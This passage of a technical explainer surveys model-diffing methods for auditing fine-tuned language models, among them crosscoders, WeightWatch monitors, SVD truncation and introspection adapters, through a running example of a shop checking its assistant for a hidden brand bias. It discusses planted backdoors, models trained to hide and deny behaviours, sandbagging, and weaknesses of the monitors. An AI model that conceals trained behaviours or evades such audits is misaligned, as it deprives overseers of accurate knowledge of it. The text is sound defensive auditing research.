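The activation differences clearly helped, but an agent could earn a grade of 2 without finding any side effects. For a model with a false belief about baking, the agent only had to identify baking as the subject. For a misaligned model, it only had to recognise the subject of the bad advice, even if it missed the broader misalignment. The method is therefore better at revealing the subject of the training data than the training's other effects.

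Single words and steered answers also describe a vector only crudely. Natural language autoencoders may do better because they learn to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests one on activation differences between models, which the autoencoder had not been specifically trained to describe, and finds the approach promising.

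### Why narrow training leaves such clear traces

The researchers suspected that overfitting caused the model's activations to represent cakes even at the start of a web page about something else. If every training document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always representing baking in its activations, whatever the text so far.

They tested this by removing the change along the average difference vector, δ, and leaving everything else as it was. At each position, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation with

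P h_base + (I − P) h_fine-tuned

Here P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. For example, if activations have two numbers and δ points along the first, a base activation of (1, 5) and a fine-tuned activation of (3, 2) give (1, 2).

After this replacement, all three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, so the constant shift had been helping with that task. The Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the shift reflected overfitting. The Gemma model became slightly worse at it, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced activations along unrelated directions. They attribute this to Gemma's activations having changed so much that any replacement was disruptive.

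More varied training data should then weaken the trace. When the researchers added 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts, the trace became much weaker. With 40,000 web texts, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2. Some of this loss may reflect weaker learning, because mixing the data also reduced the Llama model's belief in the false facts. Belief fell much less in the other two models, so weaker learning probably doesn't explain most of the loss. Diff Mining worked better on such mixtures, as the previous section described.

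Broad training, such as the kind that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, left little or no readable trace, while training on a specialised field left a partial one. But the trace of narrow training can remain readable when a model has also had much broader training. The agents did about as well when the researchers compared their false-fact models with the original text predictors as when they compared them with the chat models.

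The shop's few thousand replies cover a fairly narrow range of topics, so the method would probably produce words about deliveries, appliances and short answers. The brand would appear only if fine-tuning had made the model more likely to mention it in any kind of text. If the change occurred only in requests for recommendations, and one web text in 1,000 contained such a request, averaging would shrink the change to a thousandth of its size. The shop could instead average over its customers' requests, using the last token before the answer, when the assistant is about to recommend something.

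### Learning one dictionary for both models

A crosscoder is designed to separate the changes that an average mixes together. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined how far crosscoder results can be trusted.

For each piece of text, the crosscoder calculates how active every feature j is. This activity, fⱼ, is a single number that applies to both models. Each feature also has two decoder vectors, one for each model, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild their activations:

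ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,base + b_base

ĥ_ft = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,ft + b_ft

The vectors b are constants, and "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. Training minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_ft − ĥ_ft‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,ft‖)

The first two terms measure the crosscoder's error in reconstructing each model's activations. The last term, an L1 penalty weighted by λ, encourages the crosscoder to use few features.

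If a feature is useful for only one model, its decoder vector for the other should shrink towards zero. Researchers measure this with the relative norm:

½ × (1 + (‖dⱼ,ft‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,ft‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖))

A feature whose vectors are equally long in both models gets 0.5. If its vector has length 2 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the base model, it gets 0.75, and if the base model's vector has length 0, it gets 1. Minder and colleagues treated features with values above 0.9 as belonging only to the fine-tuned model and those with values below 0.1 as belonging only to the base model.

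#### Features that only look new

When Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, 3,176 features seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most of them turned out to be present in both models. The L1 penalty can produce such false findings in two ways.

The first is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature's activity is 1 and a model's activations contain it at strength c. Ignoring the other features, training minimises (c − n)² + λn over the decoder length n, which gives n = c − λ/2, or zero if c is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 in the fine-tuned model gets a decoder of length 0.9. If its strength in the base model is 0.08, its decoder there has length 0. The feature then looks new, although fine-tuning only strengthened it.

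The other is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for each model. Suppose both models represent refunds with a vector of length 1. A single shared feature with activity f adds f × (1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty, and two separate features add the same amount, f + f. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared feature, so an investigator may see a "new" refund feature in the fine-tuned model and overlook the matching one in the base model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

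Latent scaling tests whether a feature that seems new in the chat model is also present in the base model. It finds the multiple of the feature that best fits the base model's activations, and does the same for the chat model. If the ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple is near zero, the feature is specific to the chat model; if it is near one, both models have it. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error shows which artefact caused a false finding.

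A better remedy is to avoid the L1 penalty. BatchTopK training keeps only the most active features across each batch of text. This reduces shrinkage because it doesn't directly penalise long decoder vectors. It also discourages decoupling, because describing refunds with two features takes up two of the limited places instead of one. With this change, most of the features that looked specific to the chat model really were.

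#### What the features explain

Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own token probabilities. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, the half with the higher norms closed 50% of the gap over nine tokens near the start of the answer, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, a higher relative norm did not indicate a more important feature.

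Even using all the BatchTopK features closed 78% of the gap at the start of answers but only 59% over full answers. Over full answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild was at least as informative as the part it rebuilt. A bias could easily be in the missing part, so finding no suspicious feature is weak evidence that there is no bias.

The features that Minder and colleagues found were specific and often easy to understand. One was active when a user stated something false, another when a user asked about the model's own feelings, and another when a user had asked for an answer of a certain length. Several were active on different kinds of request that the model should refuse. About 40% of the chat-only features were mainly active on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Web pages don't contain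 these markers, so a comparison should include properly formatted conversations. Using only web text could miss much of what makes a chatbot behave as it does.

The crosscoder also gives each feature a single activity for both models, so it cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that is now active in different situations. In the shop's case, the downloaded chat model already had information about the brand and sometimes recommended it, so fine-tuning probably didn't create a concept of the brand. It may instead have made the existing concept more active when a customer asks for advice. A list of features that exist only in the fine-tuned model might not include that concept.

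### Training on the difference itself

A crosscoder uses most of its capacity to reconstruct what the models have in common. An alternative is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the difference. These difference SAEs have found features in Gemma's chat training for role play and for expressing uncertainty. Some features mainly make certain words less likely, which helps find behaviour that fine-tuning has suppressed.

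In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a difference SAE with a crosscoder on a small model with a planted backdoor. The model wrote database code with a security hole if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and was trained to write safe code if it gave 2023. Kumar scored how well each one's best single feature separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. The difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder no more than 0.01.

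The F1 score of 0.40 was the highest possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore flag only a quarter of the samples with the trigger. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.25, giving an F1 score of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

Still, the test put crosscoders at an avoidable disadvantage. Kumar used the L1 penalty that causes the artefacts described above and trained on only 250,000 tokens, while other crosscoder studies have used 100 million or more. The experiment covered one backdoor with one random seed. Choosing the best feature required knowing which prompts contained the trigger, whereas an investigator looking for an unknown bias would have to find that feature among thousands.

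#### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, kept the joint dictionary but changed what it has to learn. Narrow fine-tuning may alter only a few activations, and by small amounts, so an ordinary crosscoder can ignore these changes and still rebuild nearly everything. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 20% of its features for what the models share and adds a term to the loss:

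‖(h_ft − h_base) − (D_ft − D_base) z‖²

Here z contains the activations of only the non-shared features, and D_ft and D_base contain those features' decoder vectors for the fine-tuned and base models. The shared features can't contribute to this term, so the non-shared features must account for the difference between the models.

The training text also helps reveal differences. Kassem and colleagues used the base model to answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model to answer the other half. They then ran both models on all of the answers. If fine-tuning has changed how the model writes, some of this text will contain the changed behaviour, even though nobody selected the prompts to reveal it.

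Kassem and colleagues applied Delta-Crosscoder to ten model organisms and examined only the three non-shared features weighted most towards the fine-tuned model in each. In all ten, steering with at least one of these features controlled the trained behaviour. An earlier crosscoder with reserved shared features succeeded on six organisms, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features succeeded on four. Delta-Crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data where this was available, which would make the task easier, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

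In the emergently misaligned models, the method found two separate features. Strengthening the first produced harmful suggestions. Strengthening the second made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them comply with harmful ones. An investigator would want to know about both features, because bad advice and weakened refusals may need different repairs.

The preference for cats was harder to control. Steering had weak effects on general prompts, and in the base model it produced enthusiasm for animals generally. The feature's label was clearer than its effect, because the feature was most active on text about cats and on number patterns like those in the training data. The Activation Difference Lens also did better on the cat-preference model when a language model had to guess the training objective from each method's output. The two methods did about equally well on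 the misaligned and false-fact models.

To check for false findings, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and found no feature that leaned noticeably towards either copy. The result is reassuring, but the test is not very demanding, because identical models have identical activations on the same text. As with Diff Mining, a model fine-tuned on neutral data would be a better control.

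### Comparing models with different architectures

The shop might want to compare its assistant with a competitor's, or a new release with an older model of a different design. Subtracting activations won't work, because the vectors can have different lengths and their entries have unrelated meanings. A crosscoder can still learn which directions in one model correspond to which in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use a crosscoder to compare models of different designs, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

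The dedicated-feature crosscoder divides its dictionary into three parts: one shared by both models and a small one for each model alone. Features in a model's own part have a decoder of exactly zero for the other model, so they can't help reconstruct that model's activations. In a standard crosscoder, every feature can reduce the reconstruction error for both models, which pushes features towards being shared.

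Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Suppressing the feature produced a more truthful answer, and strengthening it produced propaganda. Strengthening a Llama feature made that model assert American superiority, but suppressing the feature had no clear effect.

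The researchers were already looking for political features because of earlier research, so a better example of unsupervised discovery is their comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. They found a feature that made GPT-OSS refuse requests for copyrighted text, a difference they had not known about. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented text instead of reproducing the original.

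These are the best results from a list that, according to Anthropic, contained thousands of candidates. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the supposedly exclusive features don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They searched the automatically generated labels for anything concerning, then tested those features. The label search could have missed a bias with an innocuous label, such as "kitchen appliance brands".

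The results also vary between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, which differed in random seed or in how much of the dictionary was exclusive. The American feature appeared in four, and narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three. Users of the method should train several crosscoders, because a feature's absence from one run is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

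This method is a poor choice for comparing the shop's assistant with the model it downloaded. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are pairs of nearly identical features with one in each model's exclusive part.

### From a changed feature to a cause

These experiments show why the three claims about a feature need separate evidence. Many of the high relative norms in the L1 crosscoder came from the training penalty, so a high norm alone doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the feature. Repeating the analysis with another method or applying latent scaling can test whether it did.

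A language model usually writes a feature's label after seeing the texts on which the feature is most active. The label describes when the feature is active, which may differ from how it affects the model's output. Jiralerspong and Bricken's system labelled one GPT-OSS feature as about OpenAI in general, but strengthening the feature made the model say it was ChatGPT. They also found clearly labelled features for Falun Gong in Qwen and for conflicts involving Native Americans in Llama, but steering with these features had no consistent effect.

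Steering by adding a feature can show that the feature is able to produce a behaviour, but not that the fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on it. In their baking experiment, Kassem and colleagues also steered the base model, which had not been trained on the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Its answers correctly rejected the claim, but agreed with it when they added the feature that Delta-Crosscoder had found. Testing whether the fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on a feature requires removing the feature from that model and checking whether the behaviour weakens. In the misaligned models, removal had a smaller effect than addition, so other parts of the model may have contributed.

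If the shop finds a feature that is most active on the brand's name, it should first check whether fine-tuning made the feature more active when customers ask for recommendations. An increase would show a change, but the feature might also respond to complaints about the brand. The shop should then remove the feature and collect several hundred new recommendations. If the brand's share falls from 6% to about 2.5%, the feature probably accounts for most of the bias. Removing an unrelated feature of similar size would test whether disturbing the model is enough to cause the fall.

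### Predicting side effects without the training data

In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to predict which subjects or behaviours fine-tuning had damaged. Their system, MNEME, runs the original and fine-tuned models on general text, so it doesn't need the fine-tuning data. It learns features with BatchTopK, then uses decoder lengths or latent scaling to estimate which features fine-tuning strengthened or weakened. A language model then describes each feature and assigns it to a category such as chemistry or law.

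One test of MNEME used three models that had been made to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and had become worse at some other school and university subjects as a result. MNEME identified 96% of these subjects for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 92% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Choosing subjects at random identified 47%, and GPT-4o, which had to guess from the topic of the fine-tuning, did no better.

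The percentage that Kassem and colleagues call accuracy is normally called recall. It is the share of damaged subjects that the system flagged. Flagging undamaged subjects doesn't lower it, so a system that flagged every subject would score 100%. These figures alone therefore don't show how much work MNEME would save an investigator.

MNEME's advantage over GPT-4o was largest when the damage was hard to guess. For a model that had become extremely obedient after training on ten examples with no explicitly harmful content, MNEME found 82% of the harmful categories, while GPT-4o's guesses covered 37%. But after fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions, MNEME found 93% and GPT-4o 94%. GPT-4o probably did well here because it is widely known that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The results for emergent misalignment are less clear, since the paper gives 50% in its introduction and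 68% in its results table.

MNEME makes its predictions from changed features and their labels. Kassem and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational, because they did not test whether the features cause the damage. Such evidence may be enough to decide what to check next. If MNEME reported a stronger "consumer products" category, the shop would have a reason to ask about products but would still have to find the brand.

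### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

With all the methods so far, the intended change can hide off-target biases. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai address this by training a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's normal behaviour, then looking for prompts on which the two still differ.

They start with a public model that they assume to be clean, which doesn't have to be the suspect's exact base model. They fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts so that its activations match the suspect's at every layer. This requires no labels or generated answers. They then give both models a much wider range of prompts and score each one by how far the activations still differ at its last token:

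score = Σₗ (1 − cosine similarity of the two activations at layer l)

The reference should have learned whatever the suspect does on ordinary prompts. If the suspect does something unusual in a rare situation that the training prompts didn't cover, the reference has had no chance to learn it, and the score should be high.

One test model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The evaluation used 518 groups of prompts on different subjects, written by a language model that wasn't told about any hidden behaviour. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter didn't trigger the quotations, but as a group they still scored about six standard deviations above average. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 standard deviations above average. Prompts similar to the trigger can also stand out, so an investigator doesn't need to guess the exact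 trigger.

The method ranked relevant groups better than chance for all twelve suspect models. The signal was strong for a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests, but weak for political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where the ranking scored 0.22 against 0.16 for random order. Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups close to the hidden behaviours. They advise particular caution about a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. Its one relevant group ranked first, but this may only show that the model was trained heavily in that area.

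One major advantage of the method for the shop is that it should remove most of the intended change from the comparison. The assistant gives shorter answers to almost every prompt, so the reference should learn brevity too. But the brand bias could also disappear, because the reference will learn that preference if the training prompts include many requests for product recommendations. Haselhorst and colleagues state that behaviour without a narrow trigger is outside the method's scope.

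The shop could leave out one kind of customer question at a time and check whether the models differ most on the questions it left out. Nobody tested this variation in these experiments, and the models would probably differ somewhat on any unfamiliar subject. Even a clear result would only rank the prompts. The shop would learn that something unusual happens when customers ask for recommendations, but it would have to compare the answers to find out what.

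### Searching when there is no base model

If the shop had lost the original model and had no suitable substitute, it could still search with unsupervised steering vectors. This technique adds a vector θ of fixed length R to an early layer and adjusts its direction to change a later layer's activations as much as possible, without specifying what the change should be. Starting from different random directions, or requiring the vectors to be at right angles to each other, gives a variety of vectors to try. If R is too small, the answers hardly change, and if it is too large, they become nonsense. At intermediate lengths, many vectors only reword the answer, but a few can make the model behave very differently, such as by treating every question as if it were about a video game or complying with requests it would normally refuse. This can uncover behaviour that ordinary prompts don't reveal,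 including planted backdoors. But a vector can also push the activations into states that no real prompt would produce, so the shop would have to check whether customers could ever see the behaviour. And if a vector made the assistant enthusiastic about the brand, the shop still couldn't tell whether the enthusiasm came from fine-tuning or was already in the downloaded model.

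## What do the changed weights reveal?

Comparing answers, probabilities or activations can reveal a bias only if the investigator runs the models on text that brings out some trace of it. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's requires no text, and it gives everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes that matter only in situations nobody thought to test. But the result is millions or billions of small numbers, and the investigator still has to work out what they do.

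### Splitting the change into parts

Most of a model's weights are in matrices that multiply an activation to produce another vector. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by ΔW, its output for a given activation a changes by ΔW a.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits ΔW into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. It multiplies the activation's component along v by σ and adds that much of u to the output. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest.

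For example, take the matrix with rows (3, −0.8) and (4, 0.6). Its strongest part has v₁ = (1, 0), u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and σ₁ = 5. The other part has v₂ = (0, 1), u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) and σ₂ = 1. An activation of (1, 0) changes the output by (3, 4), which has length 5, while an activation of (0, 1) changes it by (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. Keeping just the strongest part leaves a simpler matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0).

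The strongest parts may carry what fine-tuning taught because training adds up thousands of small updates. Updates shared by many examples accumulate, while those specific to one example mostly don't. This is only an intuition, and it favours the intended change, since the shop's replies are all brief and the brand bias might be in a much weaker part. But side effects can also be in the strongest part, as Nief and colleagues found for subliminal learning at low LoRA ranks.

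### Monitoring activity along the strongest directions

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) turns this idea into a method called WeightWatch. In every layer, the method takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of the two matrices whose outputs feed directly into the activations that later layers use. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 of these directions. WeightWatch runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and calculates the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction. It records the highest and lowest similarity seen so far for each direction, and flags any new input that produces a value outside that range.

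The false alarm rate falls as the method processes more conversations. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a particular direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this limit drops to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of model with a planted backdoor. For eight, it flagged at least 93% of answers to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. For the ninth, it flagged only 67%. They think this is because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal range already included them.

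They also tested three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject or stop producing harmful content. Before testing, they removed that material from the ordinary conversations. The monitor flagged 91% of answers about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of another model's answers to harmful questions. But it flagged only 36% of the third model's answers on hazardous biology and computer security.

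#### Reading the extreme conversations

An investigator can search for unknown changes by reading the conversations that set the record highs and lows. For the Harry Potter model, many of these conversations were about Harry Potter, so someone who didn't know which topic the model had been trained to unlearn could have identified it from them.

Zhong and Raghunathan then gave a million conversations to the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring conversations in at most ten words. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, but only one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. All three models had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

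Further tests supported some of these findings. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This confirms that Qwen uses emoji often, but the test only compares three chat models, so it doesn't show how much of that use came from fine-tuning. The number of emoji directions also poorly predicted how often a model used emoji, since OLMo had fewer than Llama but used emoji much more.

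OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check it. About 0.1% of the examples concerned Midjourney, and three directions reflected this. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the data, but no direction reflected it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that including a subject in the training data may not be enough to change a model's behaviour, and they recommend testing behaviour directly.

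Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the method can't detect a behaviour that never comes up in the conversations, because finding out what the directions mean requires text, even though calculating them doesn't. The shop would need to include its customers' requests for recommendations, as it would with a prompt bank. If it no longer had the original chat model, it could try applying SVD to the fine-tuned weights alone. This worked perfectly for some backdoored models but hardly better than chance for others.

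### Keeping only the strongest part

*SVD rank truncation* uses the decomposition to reduce each matrix's change to its strongest part, then adds the result to the base model to make a new model that researchers can question. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* describes tests of this method on Anthropic's AuditBench models, which were also trained not to confess their hidden behaviours. The researchers asked each new model 15 general questions about unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the test counted as a success if any guess was right.

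They tried this because a single part dominated most of the weight changes. Stable rank measures this dominance. It is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, so it would be 1 if there were only one part. For the small matrix above, it is (25 + 1) / 25 = 1.04. In the AuditBench model they examined most closely, it was mostly between 1 and 2. The researchers guessed that the strongest part might contain the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones the training to deny it, though they acknowledge having no strong theoretical reason to expect such a neat separation.

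One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. When asked about its habits, it gave only general answers. The truncated version's answer described a possible tendency to be too agreeable with users who mentioned certain professional affiliations, which is close to its actual behaviour.

The method succeeded on 85–98% of attempts with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. With models that had learned from example conversations, it succeeded on only 18–38%, which was no better than ordinary questioning. This may be partly because these models can't describe what they do. Even before they were trained to deny the behaviour, they disclosed it only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models. Their weight changes also had higher stable ranks, so the behaviour and the denial may be harder to separate.

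The shop's assistant learned from example replies, so the weaker result is more relevant here. Truncation is also supposed to remove the effect of training a model to hide its preference, and this assistant had no such training. Keeping only the strongest part of the weight change might just produce a model that gives short answers.

Truncation also works poorly when fine-tuning teaches many things at once. On the model with 52 planted biases, keeping one part revealed none. Keeping two or three parts revealed three of a possible ten, since GPT-5 made only ten guesses. With three parts, GPT-5 also suggested that reward models might be involved.

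*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares truncation with adversarial decoding, which amplifies logit differences. Adversarial decoding matched truncation's performance without needing the weights. It also worked without the base model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead. That substitute may be less useful for the shop, because there is no obvious reason why a safety prompt would remove a preference for a kettle brand. If the reference has the same preference, subtracting its logits will cancel the bias.

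### Training a model to describe its own changes

Researchers can have a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed, instead of interpreting the directions themselves. They create many fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with a known new behaviour. Then they train a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these versions, makes it correctly answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" Finally, they add the adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the same question.

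Training the adapter requires hundreds or thousands of other fine-tuned models with labelled biases, so the approach is unsupervised only in the sense that nobody has to label the new model's bias.

#### A narrow adapter

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning. They created 4,760 fine-tuned models that each talked about a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100.

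On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Asking the model directly scored 1.21, and having another model guess from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when the researchers replaced the code with an invisible character absent from its training data.

However, this adapter was nearly useless for a different kind of change. It scored 1.25 when Goel and colleagues applied it to models trained on news stories and compared its answers with the headlines. An adapter trained on the news models did equally badly on hidden topics.

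Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret codes, and it got none of the 100 test cases right. They suggest that reporting a topic may only require the model to start producing the hidden behaviour, while reporting the code requires working backwards from the behaviour to its trigger. An adapter might therefore reveal the shop's favourite brand without revealing which questions bring it up.

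#### More varied training

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader results with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a more varied set of several hundred fine-tunes. One of these introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, and another always chose the cheapest home. A second stage of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones.

An auditing agent with this adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of its attempts on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. With the adapter, the model with 52 planted biases reported 16 of them, compared with two without it. But its answers never included the goal that connected the biases, which was to get high scores from reward models.

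The adapter also produces false reports. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models trained to do deliberately badly on some tasks. Such behaviour was mentioned in 33% of its answers about these models, but also in 16% of its answers about similar models that didn't behave this way, so a single report is weak evidence.

A correct report also doesn't show that fine-tuning introduced the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues planted a behaviour in the base model before training an adapter on fine-tuned versions of it. The adapter still reported the behaviour 8–10% of the time, compared with 22–26% when fine-tuning had introduced it. The shop would have to add the adapter to the original chat model too and compare the reports.

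Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, address the shortage of labelled fine-tunes. When they trained an adapter on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' fine-tunes, it had largely memorised them after 300 steps. So they created additional examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes:

merged weights = λ × (weights of A) + (1 − λ) × (weights of B)

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Because both fine-tunes started from the same base model, the merged model tends to show some of each behaviour. A language model writes a combined description as the merged model's label.

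This raised the share of correct self-reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of about 31%. The gain was only 0.4 points for models trained on documents and then given the harder kind of training against confessing. Boëlle and colleagues suspect that these models are too different from the training examples, and averaging can't create behaviours that neither original has. An adapter also works for only one base model. The shop could use an existing adapter trained for its chat model, but training its own would cost far more than the fine-tuning it wants to check.

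#### Side effects that nobody planted

In all these tests, researchers had planted the behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 213 ordinary fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had published. Yoshida and colleagues measured how willingly each fine-tune and its original model complied with 1,523 harmful requests. They then trained adapters to report whether fine-tuning had made the model safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as cyberattacks. Their best adapter receives the original layer's output and the change from fine-tuning as separate inputs.

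For new fine-tunes in familiar categories, this adapter was right 73% of the time for Qwen and 61% for Gemma. A baseline that always gave the most common answer from the training data would have scored 65% and 54%. When the category was also new, the adapter scored 56% and 52%, and the baseline 48% and 51%. An ordinary classifier trained on the models' activations did about as well as the adapter overall, and better in one of the three test settings, but unlike the adapter it can't describe a change in words.

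This experiment is the closest of these to the shop's situation, and the gains are small. Each question also named the category to report on, so the adapter didn't have to identify which behaviour had changed.

### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

A model that already has a hidden tendency should need less training to show it openly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use this to test for a suspected behaviour:

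1. They write a few hundred examples that show the behaviour openly.
2. They fine-tune the suspect model on these examples for about 100 steps, but update only a random fraction of the trainable parameters.
3. They measure how strongly the model now shows the behaviour on new prompts, and divide this by the result of updating all the parameters.
4. They repeat the test with a control, which is either a model believed not to have the behaviour or a different behaviour in the same model.

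The fraction must be large enough for a model to learn something, but small enough that not every model learns the behaviour. Within that range, a model with the hidden tendency should learn faster. For instance, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. After training with 5% of the parameters, it did this 64% as strongly as after training with all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which other researchers had not found in this model despite an extensive search.

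On AuditBench, Kane and colleagues trained each model on 200 examples of behaviour that was related to its hidden behaviour but not identical to it. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety reviews and called for rapid deployment. All seven AuditBench models they tested learned the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B, and the difference was clearest when 10–20% of the LoRA parameters could change.

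Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. They chose seven models that already showed their hidden behaviour clearly under suitable prompts. The seven did not include a model that promotes itself, which would have been the closest to the shop's brand bias. The only control for these seven was the original Qwen, which had none of the AuditBench training. Extra training alone might make a model easier to change, so a model with a different hidden behaviour would have been a better control. Kane and colleagues made that comparison with five smaller organisms of their own, and it identified the right behaviour in four.

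The method needs examples of the behaviour, though not the prompt that triggers it, so it can't begin an unsupervised search. It would suit a shop that already suspected a bias towards one of, say, ten kettle brands. The shop could write 200 recommendations for each brand, train both of its models on each set, and check whether the assistant learns to favour one brand unusually quickly.

### Can weights alone identify a harmful fine-tune?

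*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports less encouraging results for SVD. The researchers fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful answers, refusals or ordinary tasks, and tried to identify the harmful fine-tunes from their weights, without running the models. An SVD method based on WeightWatch scored between 0.57 and 0.66 in four settings, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Measuring the total size of the weight change did better in every setting.

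Bao and colleagues' own method, TRACE, scored between 0.91 and 1.00. It averages the weight changes of known harmful fine-tunes and, separately, those of known harmless ones, then finds the mixture of the two averages that best matches the weight changes of a new fine-tune. A larger harmful share in the mixture gives the new fine-tune a higher score.

This was not a fair test of WeightWatch as a monitor. WeightWatch checks whether a particular input produces unusual activity in a model. It doesn't score the whole model, so Bao and colleagues had to invent a score, using the same labelled fine-tunes as TRACE. They also couldn't use the two matrices that WeightWatch normally examines, because their LoRA training had left those unchanged. Their version also left out the activations and ordinary conversations that WeightWatch uses to give its directions a meaning. Bao and colleagues disclose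 these changes and call their version adapted.

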